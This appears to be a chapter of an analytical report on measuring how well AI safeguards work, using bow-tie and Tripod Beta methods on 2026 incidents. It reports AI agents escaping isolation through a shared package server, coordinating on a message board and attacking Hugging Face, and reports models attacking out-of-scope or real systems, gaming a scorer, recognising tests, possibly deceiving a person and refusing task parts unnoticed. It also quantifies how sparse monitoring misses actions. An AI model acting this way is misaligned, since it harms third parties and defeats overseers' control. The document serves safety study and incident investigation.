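In September 2026, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on a simulated security exercise with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and zero for GPT-5.5.

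In the formula for the frequency of harm, these percentages contribute to the frequency of the threat. In 1,000 such runs without classifiers, Astra would complete about 292 attacks. If classifiers missed 1 attack in 100, about 3 would get through, and if they missed 1 in 5, about 58 would. The experiment cannot distinguish between these cases. AISI acknowledged that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

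The 29.2 per cent figure also does not apply to Astra's ordinary work, because AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the test and chose conditions likely to bring out this behaviour. The attacks became occasional after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. The model also often asked for permission, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated the reply as approval. A barrier analyst would examine that reply as well as the model, because a person answering the request could have refused it.

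The opposite mistake is to treat the absence of successful attacks with the safeguards on as proof that they work. Suppose a company runs an agent 100 times with its monitor on, and no unauthorised attack gets through. If the agent attempts an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs, the monitor has been tested only about six times. Six trials are too few for the 3/n shortcut, and the full formula gives a failure rate of up to 39 per cent. If the agent never attempts an attack, the runs provide no evidence of whether the monitor can stop one.

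The same experiment can test the hazard for one organisation and a barrier for another. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Twelve successes in 12 runs support a success rate of at least 78 per cent under those conditions.

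AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so for OpenAI this was a hazard test. For a company with a similar network, it also tested barriers such as single sign-on and automated protection on each computer, all of which failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that some barriers were missing: no security team watched the network or responded to alerts, and one built-in Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

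The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards. Measuring how much those safeguards reduce the risk would require repeating the exercise with them switched on.

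### When a test result expires

AISI's work on GPT-5.5 shows how quickly evidence can become out of date. After the researchers reported their six-hour jailbreak, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure describes a configuration that has since been replaced. The final version may well be stronger, but AISI could not verify it.

Replacing the model can have the same effect, as it did on the retailer's test of its action monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. A company whose monitor reads its agent's reasoning could not assume that the detection rate it measured before switching to Astra would still hold afterward.

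Configuration matters as much as the model. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that faults in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, and that even a perfect classifier is useless if it is set up wrongly. They recommend testing the whole system end to end, because a laboratory test of the classifier alone would miss such faults. The way users can access a model also limits what a test result covers. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data for biological models was effective, but that the effect might not last once users train the models further.

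The retailer's evidence table lists the age of each test. It should also record the agent's model version, the monitor's settings and the refund limit when the test was run. A change to any of these would require at least a partial retest, and so would a newly published attack that works on similar systems. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working after release, drawing on new methods as real attackers do, sometimes with the help of bug bounties.

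Developers can automate part of this testing. OpenAI says it reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against each new model, a practice called regression testing. This can reveal whether old jailbreaks work again, but it cannot replace a search for new ones.

### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model's behaviour assumes that the model would behave the same way in real use. AISI said the main limitation of its September result was that Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation. In separate tests, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found signs of test awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast.

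A model's recognition that it is in a simulation could bias a result in either direction. Suppose a model recognises the simulation in 40 per cent of runs and attacks in 29.2 per cent overall. If it never attacks when it recognises the simulation, it attacks in 49 per cent of the runs it takes to be real. If it attacks only when it recognises the simulation, it attacks in none of the runs it takes to be real. The overall rate alone is not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

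Testers can check the transcripts for signs that the model detected the simulation, and can make the simulation more realistic by basing it on real incidents. AISI did both, and concluded from the transcripts and past incidents that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation. It warned that past incidents are little help in finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and called this an urgent, unsolved problem.

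Testing a barrier can be easier, because the tester does not have to wait for the model to misbehave. The retailer's engineers wrote the 500 forbidden requests for the gateway themselves. The gateway handles a request the same way whoever sends it, so the result does not depend on whether the agent would have recognised a test. The method works less well for the action monitor, which reads the agent's plans, because an engineer's imitation of a bad plan may be easier to spot than a real one written by a model trying to hide it.

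### Who does the testing

A red team may find nothing because the barrier is strong or because the team was not very good. In the bounty programme for Anthropic's third system, participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a method that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. The programme's results alone would therefore have made the barrier look stronger than it was.

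Anthropic got better submissions by raising its top payment to $35,000, paying less for attacks that worked on only a few questions, and giving participants sample questions with the marking scheme. It is also worth giving a red team a system with known weaknesses, because a team's failure to break a safeguard is much stronger evidence if that team has broken others. The 13 vulnerabilities found in the oldest classifiers show that Anthropic's programme could attract people capable of finding such holes.

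A further problem is that developers who test their own safeguards choose the attacks, define success and decide which results to publish. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement if the tests are fair, but outsiders cannot judge this without knowing what the tests contain. The figures also cover only the model's refusals, not the separate classifiers that back them up.

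Outside testers have found problems that a developer's own staff missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack on the AI itself and got past those protections in about half of its attempts. Testing each protection separately could easily have missed the combined attack.

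Anthropic also had CAISI, AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI attack versions of its classifiers. Using outside testers reduces the problem of developers testing their own safeguards, but the testers depend on the developer for access. OpenAI's agreements with CAISI and AISI are voluntary, so a government tester may need the company to provide the final version of a safeguard in time to check it.

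## Records from deployed systems

Outside testers measure a barrier only against attacks they chose to stage. In service, the barrier faces malicious complaints from real fraudsters and honest complaints that look malicious, and the retailer's clerk checks refunds on busy days as well as quiet ones. Operating records also cover months or years, so they can reveal a slow decline that a one-day test would miss. If the clerk cancelled 12 refunds in January and 3 in December, the clerk may have become less careful, or fraudsters may have sent fewer malicious complaints. It is impossible to tell which from the cancellation log alone.

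### Scoring barriers from occurrence reports

The UK Civil Aviation Authority estimates that it receives more than 30,000 occurrence reports a year, in which people in the industry describe accidents and near misses in their own words. In *Enhancing Bowtie Hazard Analysis*, Ricketts (2025) used reports about lithium batteries, which can catch fire on board, to score the barriers on an existing bow-tie.

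He read 1,300 reports and marked each barrier they mentioned as effective, ineffective or unclear. This took about an hour for every 25 reports, so he trained a language model to do the same. About two-thirds of the model's results were correct, but it found only 41 per cent of those it should have found. He then ran it on a thousand reports, grouped similar barriers and averaged their scores.

X-ray screening scored well because many reports described it finding batteries in luggage. The form that warns the captain about dangerous cargo scored badly, often because it contained wrong information. The bow-tie omitted both this form and the ice buckets that cabin crew use to cool burning devices. Reports of badly stowed electric wheelchairs mentioned no barrier, although the bow-tie includes one for securing the load. Ricketts advises safety managers to pay particular attention to reports like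 these, since they may point to places with no working defence.

X-ray screening could have received the same good score even if the scanner had missed half the batteries, because a missed battery that never catches fire produces no report. The method is better at finding barriers that fail visibly, and barriers missing from the diagram, than at measuring failure rates.

The retailer could score its own barriers from staff accounts of complaints that went wrong. Ricketts recommends a fixed format for such reports that gives the consequence, the barriers and how well each worked, and then the suspected cause. Staff would need some training, because even safety professionals disagree about what counts as a barrier.

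### Updating a failure rate in service

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes a way to combine test results with operating records. The aim is to detect *practical drift*, in which staff gradually relax safeguards to improve performance and don't notice the growing risk because there have been no accidents.

Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera. One barrier switches the camera system off when it can no longer be trusted. In invented test data, the barrier worked in 24 of 32 trials, or 75 per cent. The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts, and over the next ten taxi operations the barrier fails four times. Adding the two records together gives a new success rate:

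(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 0.71

Denney and Pai also update the probability that the runway markings are hard to see, and calculate that the aircraft is 1.49 times as likely as before to run off the side of the runway. The risk stays in the "low" category, so a manager who looked only at the category would see no change. When the operator relaxes a second barrier, the probability of running off the side rises to about 15 times the original and exceeds the agreed limit, possibly before any aircraft has left the runway.

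The example also shows how easily an analyst can miscount demands. Denney and Pai count all ten operations as demands on the barrier, but assume that the markings were hard to see only in the four where the barrier failed. These counts conflict if poor markings are the only reason for the barrier to act. If there were four demands, the barrier failed every time and its combined success rate is 67 per cent; if there were ten, the threat is more common than they assumed. Either correction would increase the estimated risk.

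A single average can also hide large differences between conditions. In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) calculate a barrier's chance of success from the current state of the system and its surroundings. In their simulated car, automatic braking becomes less reliable as rain gets heavier and does not work if the radar fails. They estimated the reliability of another barrier, the car's main controller, from 300 simulated scenes. The simulator produced the threat exactly once per scene, so they knew the number of demands. Across 608 later runs, the estimated collision rates correlated strongly with the collisions that occurred, though the method overestimated the highest rates.

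The retailer could likewise keep a live risk estimate that tracks whether its order database is up, since an outage disables all three barriers. The earlier figure of 10.7 successful attacks in 1,000 is an average across two conditions. Fewer than 1 attack in 1,000 succeeds while the database is up, and all of them succeed while it is down. A live estimate would give the retailer a reason to suspend the agent during outages.

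Neither paper measures a safeguard on today's language models. To use either method, a developer would need to record demands and failures for each barrier, along with the conditions at the time.

### What AI developers publish

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub how many accounts it bans, and updates the page about every six months. The table combines the editions of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last column is the number of bans overturned divided by the number of appeals in the same period.

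| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic may have had more customers, more abusers among them or better detection. It also widened its listed grounds for enforcement from its usage policy alone, in the August 2025 edition, to include its terms of service and its rules on where people may use its products. The later counts could therefore include people banned for logging in from an unsupported country as well as people banned for writing malware.

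Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in early 2026, about 0.4 per cent of the total, which gives some information about false alarms. If people who didn't appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. The real number is probably lower, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, but the published figures don't allow a more precise estimate.

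Anthropic's child-safety figures are more useful because they separate two detectors. Of 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in early 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Those 2,018 reports are roughly what the classifier adds to matching. A year earlier, when the company described only matching, it reported 613 pieces of content. Better detection probably explains part of the increase, but Anthropic also switched to counting reports instead of pieces of content.

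Anthropic's threat reports describe individual cases of misuse, including a cyber-espionage campaign that relied on AI. A case like this proves that a failure pathway is real and may show which barrier stopped the misuse or failed to stop it. These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because undetected misuse goes unreported.

OpenAI (2025) lists public bug bounties and monitoring after release among its safeguards. This shows that the programmes exist, but a reader can't judge a barrier from a bounty without also knowing how many people tried to get past it, for how long and how successful they were. Cunningham and colleagues report figures of this kind.

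### Coverage and response times

The most detailed operating figures concern Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use. A security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the share of each kind of traffic that the company's monitors read:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent set-ups | 100% |
| Other extended reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% |
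| Significant actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If an agent takes ten harmful actions and the company samples each one independently at a rate of 25 per cent, the monitor has a 94 per cent chance of reading at least one. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance is 2 per cent. A small sample can show how common bad actions are across millions of requests, but it is a very poor barrier against any particular bad action. These monitors also read the traffic afterwards, so they cannot stop an action that does its damage at once.

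A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers. ai.rud.is doesn't give the number of alerts before filtering or how many of the 50 proved genuine, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents, so the percentages in the table may be out of date.

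A recorded response time depends on whether it is measured from when the problem began or from when the company learned of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that contractors obtained an access key and used Anthropic's models for work outside their assignments. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had been open for several weeks. A retailer that recorded only the time from discovery to containment in a similar incident would greatly underestimate how much money a fraudster could take.

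A news item on Webull, an online trading platform, cites the same risk report for a case in which Claude agents refused parts of a task and their operators did not notice until a manual review three days later. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an agent outside the monitoring system deleted a large number of computing jobs, which staff discovered because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

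### The denominator problem

Calculating a monitor's probability of failure on demand requires the total number of demands, but the monitor's log records only the demands it recognises. Suppose the retailer's action monitor flagged 90 malicious complaints last year. If fraudsters sent 100, the monitor missed 10 and its probability of failure on demand was 10 per cent. If they sent 1,000, the log would contain the same 90 entries, but the monitor missed 910 and the probability was 91 per cent.

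Tracking the count over time doesn't solve this. If the monitor flags 180 complaints next year, fraudsters may have sent twice as many, or the monitor may have caught twice the share of them.

An empty log is just as ambiguous. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges there. One setting, an escalation factor in barrier terms, turned off both blocking and the record of flagged traffic. An analyst who checked the log would have found no sign of misuse, even if it had occurred, and no sign that the barrier was down.

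### Estimating what a monitor missed

The retailer's security team can test the monitor with staged attacks. If the team mixes 60 staged complaints into the year's traffic and the monitor catches 48, its detection rate is about 80 per cent. The 90 real detections would then imply about 113 real attempts, of which the monitor missed about 23. Because chance affects the result of the 60 trials, the number of real attempts could be between about 100 and 130. The estimate holds only if the staged complaints are as hard to detect as the real ones. If fraudsters have found a method that the security team has not thought of, the monitor could be missing hundreds more.

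Reading a random sample of the complaints that the monitor did not flag avoids this assumption, but misuse is rare, so the sample has to be large. Suppose the agent handles 50,000 complaints a year and reviewers read 1,000 unflagged ones without finding an attack. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3 per cent of the unflagged complaints could still be malicious, or about 150 missed attacks. The monitor's failure rate could be as high as 62 per cent. To show that the monitor missed no more than 10 attacks, reviewers would have to read about a quarter of the year's complaints and find no attacks among them.

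Reviewers can save effort by reading more of the complaints that the monitor scored as nearly suspicious, as long as they correct for this oversampling in the calculation. They should still read some low-scoring complaints, because an attack that completely fooled the monitor would be among them. They also have to recognise an attack, which may be difficult if the only sign is a false bank account.

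Outside reports give a minimum for the monitor's failure rate. If customers and banks report 15 frauds that the monitor did not flag, there were at least 105 attempts, and the monitor missed at least 14 per cent of them. The true rate may be higher, and the reports can't show by how much, because some victims never notice the fraud and attacks stopped by other barriers have no victims. The main value of these reports is that they don't depend on the retailer's own systems, as Anthropic found with the contractors.

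The Next Web reports that after discovering the eleven-month gap, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, screen every message that people had sent in the stored conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is much better evidence than an empty log. But the staff review, as described, covered only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so it does not show how many harmful ones the model missed. A random sample of the unflagged transcripts, or some planted examples, would have helped to estimate that number.

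### Selection and outside access

Developers decide most of what outsiders learn about these records. When Anthropic launched its Transparency Hub, it chose to publish figures on bans, appeals, overturned bans, child-safety reports and government requests for data. These figures count actions the company took or requests it received, but they don't estimate how much misuse it failed to detect.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revealed far more. Because of the classifier gap, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems remained undiscovered. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) considers the report moderately reassuring because the company disclosed a good deal that it did not have to, but only on the assumption that it did not leave out the worst. Readers have some reason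 to question that assumption. Anthropic had a Claude model review the draft, and according to The Next Web, its review included an objection that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents.

Selection also makes companies hard to compare. The Next Web says that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking developers by the number of failures they disclose would put Anthropic near the bottom and give the others a reason not to disclose theirs. Better monitoring can also make a company look worse, since a company that reads 25 per cent of its traffic will find more bad behaviour than one that reads 0.2 per cent, even if their agents behave identically.

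Standard indicators could correct for this if they included coverage with every count. For each barrier, a developer could report the share of traffic it covers, its results on planted cases, its false-alarm rate and the hours it was out of service. Response times should include both the delay before detection and the delay before containment. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) shows that companies can work with a common format, since its content moderation figures follow templates prescribed by EU rules. A template that required only enforcement counts would still have the denominator problem.

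Outside access could address the selection itself. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on unpublished evidence, including some internal monitoring results. In both cases Anthropic still chose what to write down or hand over. An outsider who could draw a random sample from the raw traffic, or plant test cases without warning the monitoring team, would depend much less on the company's choices. One METR employee came closer to this in early 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which the company had fixed by August.

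## Investigations of AI incidents

Operating records often show that a barrier failed but not why. After a serious incident, an investigator can follow a single failure pathway from beginning to end and ask whether each barrier on it was present, was switched on and worked, and if not, why not.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

Suppose the retailer pays £90 to a fraudster who gave false bank details. The action monitor was off because an engineer had forgotten to turn it back on after a load test. The permission gateway was on and followed its rules, which allowed the refund because it matched the complaint and was below £100. The payment hold delayed the refund for 24 hours, and then the clerk approved it. Comparing the account with the one used for the purchase would have exposed the fraud, but the retailer had never introduced that check.

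*Tripod Beta* is a method for classifying and explaining such failures. Shell developed it from accident research it funded in the 1980s and 1990s. In the method's terms, the monitor and the payment hold were failed barriers, the bank-account check was a missing barrier, and the gateway was an inadequate barrier because it worked as designed but could not stop this event. Investigators class a barrier that stops the sequence as effective, so they can also apply the method to near misses.

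The investigator first sets out what happened in groups of three: an agent of change, the object it affects and the resulting event. (An "agent" in this sense need not be an AI agent.) Here a false complaint acts on the company's money and produces a wrong payment. A longer accident needs several groups, with the event from one becoming the agent or object in the next. The investigator then marks the barriers that should have interrupted the sequence and traces each failure back through three levels. For the monitor, they might be:

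- *Immediate cause:* the engineer did not switch the monitor back on.
- *Precondition:* the engineer was rushing to meet a release date, and no warning showed that the monitor was off.
- *Underlying cause:* managers set release dates without allowing time for safety checks, and nobody had the job of confirming that safeguards were working after a test.

Retraining the engineer would address only the immediate cause, so a colleague could still make the same mistake. The underlying cause matters more because it could weaken several barriers at once, which makes it a possible source of common-cause failure.

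### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit a stated software vulnerability. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research released a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

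The agents ran in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared internal package server. Some agents found that they could leave messages for one another on this server and exploit flaws in it to reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

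| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network, a day after gaining administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
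| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and began to rebuild it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
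| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

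If the top event is "an agent reaches the internet without permission", it first occurred 46 days before the attack. OpenAI's rebuilt server closed the original route, but agents found another within two days. The new server blocked three early attempts to get out, but by the formula for clean trials, that result is consistent with it failing to block as many as 63 per cent of attempts, even if the three were independent.

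Investigators also disagree about what the agents were looking for. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI also describes a search for answers. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by a forbidden method. OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

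This difference affects which barriers would have helped. Storing the answers more securely would be a sensible response to attempted theft, but it would have done little to stop agents that no longer needed the answers. Removing impossible tasks might have helped more. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

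### The barriers in the Hugging Face incident

The table applies the four questions to the main barriers. Where the published accounts do not state a cause, the table gives the most likely one, marked as inferred.

| Barrier | Status | Evidence | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to stay within scope | Present but failed | More than 90 per cent of agents already active on the board joined the attack | Training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour |
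| Isolation from the internet | Present and on, but bypassed | Agents got out in May and again in July | A shared server contained unknown flaws |
| Production safeguards | Off by design | The agents ran without cyber classifiers, production instructions or automatic review of risky actions | OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Missing from these tests | OpenAI had concentrated it on staff's use of coding agents | OpenAI saw less need for it in research tests (inferred) |
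| Security monitoring | Present, worked in part | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but none reported during the attack | Not explained |
| Escalation of alerts | Present but failed | Staff let the evaluation continue in June and resumed testing in July | No clear rules on who should stop a test, or when (inferred) |
| Hugging Face's detection | Present, worked late | The company found the intrusion itself, after agents had reached several internal systems | Many weak signals, and slow weekend alerts (inferred) |

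**Training.** Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the activity was out of scope. As a barrier, the models' training therefore had a failure rate above 0.9 under these conditions. The 533 agents were not independent trials, because most of them ran on the same model and read the same messages.

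OpenAI found a likely reason in its training records. One agent was told to recreate a program without seeing it. It found a way to copy the hidden original and received a reward for the result. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one training run. The research model had also been in training while agents could use the package server to exchange messages and reach the internet. An isolation failure that OpenAI left unfixed in May may therefore have helped teach the model the behaviour that broke isolation again in July. A bow-tie diagram of the July test alone would not show that connection.

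OpenAI's isolation measures included a direct block on internet traffic, which stopped an agent on 9 July. The agent then got out through the package server. The agents needed this server to get software for their tasks, but it created a second pathway with fewer barriers. OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. In Tripod Beta, that understanding is the precondition. Engineers had not planned for agents that would find new flaws in a supporting service and tell hundreds of other agents about them.

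OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. In preliminary experiments after the event, its production set-up and instructions cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. A separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

These results are encouraging for customers, but they only partly show how to make a test safe. ExploitGym tests models on the kind of work that the cyber classifiers block, so it could not measure much with the classifiers on. Reducing the 700 attackers a hundredfold would also leave about seven, and a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. Seven agents might never have found one another, though. Reviewing actions that reach outside the test looks more promising, because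 testers might be able to leave that safeguard on without hiding the abilities they want to measure.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. But the company developed its search methods with hindsight, and it does not give a false-alarm rate. The claim would be stronger if the system also caught planted incidents that its designers had not seen.

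An alert also has to lead to action. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the monitoring alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A monitor is not fully independent of the threat if the agents can obtain its credentials.

The failure to escalate is the hardest to excuse as bad luck. By 27 June, responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. The immediate cause was that on-call staff advised against stopping the test. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the message board's existence and significance in early July, which is part of the precondition for the failure.

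OpenAI's fixes are the main evidence of the underlying cause. The company is now writing rules for when to escalate misbehaviour by agents, which teams to involve and who may pause a test, which suggests that these rules were previously absent or unclear. OpenAI also says such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security team could reasonably have seen the hacking as the expected result of a hacking test, while an alignment team would have recognised that the agents were ignoring their limits.

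All three alerts came at a weekend, as did most of the attack. OpenAI does not say whether staffing played a part.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security signals with finding the intrusion. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as explaining that this was difficult because thousands of failed attempts concealed the successful one. About 58 hours passed between the first leak of internal data and the last action that Hugging Face recovered. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

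Other barriers at Hugging Face limited the damage. Its access controls blocked one agent's attempts to reach more of the system, and a change that an agent proposed to the company's private code never went into use. The only customer content agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests.

Safeguards on commercial AI models also hindered the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with these models, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A filter that cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker is an escalation factor for an incident response team.

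### Gaps in OpenAI's account

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticises OpenAI for omitting the exact prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to her question about it. She also notes that OpenAI's report contains no code and none of the real messages between agents that its staff had shown at a conference. The joint report fills some of these gaps. It includes messages and extracts from the agents' reasoning, and says that the agents were clearly instructed to use only the intended vulnerability.

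The missing account of OpenAI's decisions is more serious for a barrier analyst. The technical report says a team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but not whom the team told or why the access continued. It does not explain the reasons for the advice of 27 June or say who approved the restart on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats these signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing its processes. The report describes the technical failures in detail, but an investigator could not complete a Tripod Beta analysis from it.

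The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues could not identify the missing causes either. Its agreed scope excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's response, the origins of the behaviour in training and the planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, whereas Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises.

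OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the joint report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They praise the company's openness. They also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

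Some critics want stronger terms for investigations. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called for the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Those records would settle the dispute over the prompt but would not show why a person decided to let a test continue.

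### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's systems to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. Isolation was therefore missing, whereas at OpenAI agents defeated isolation that was in place. Neither company had checked every route to the internet before testing or monitored the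 logs in real time.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued each time.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though only after breaking in.

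Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how they began, since the models had false information about their environment. It fits the Opus runs less well, because the model continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic sees the internal model's behaviour as a possible sign of improvement, but one incident per model is too little evidence for a trend.

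AISI's case happened between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the actions occurred in 10 of the attempts, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In the most serious sequence, the model tried persistently, and possibly deceptively, to get a real person to accept its code.

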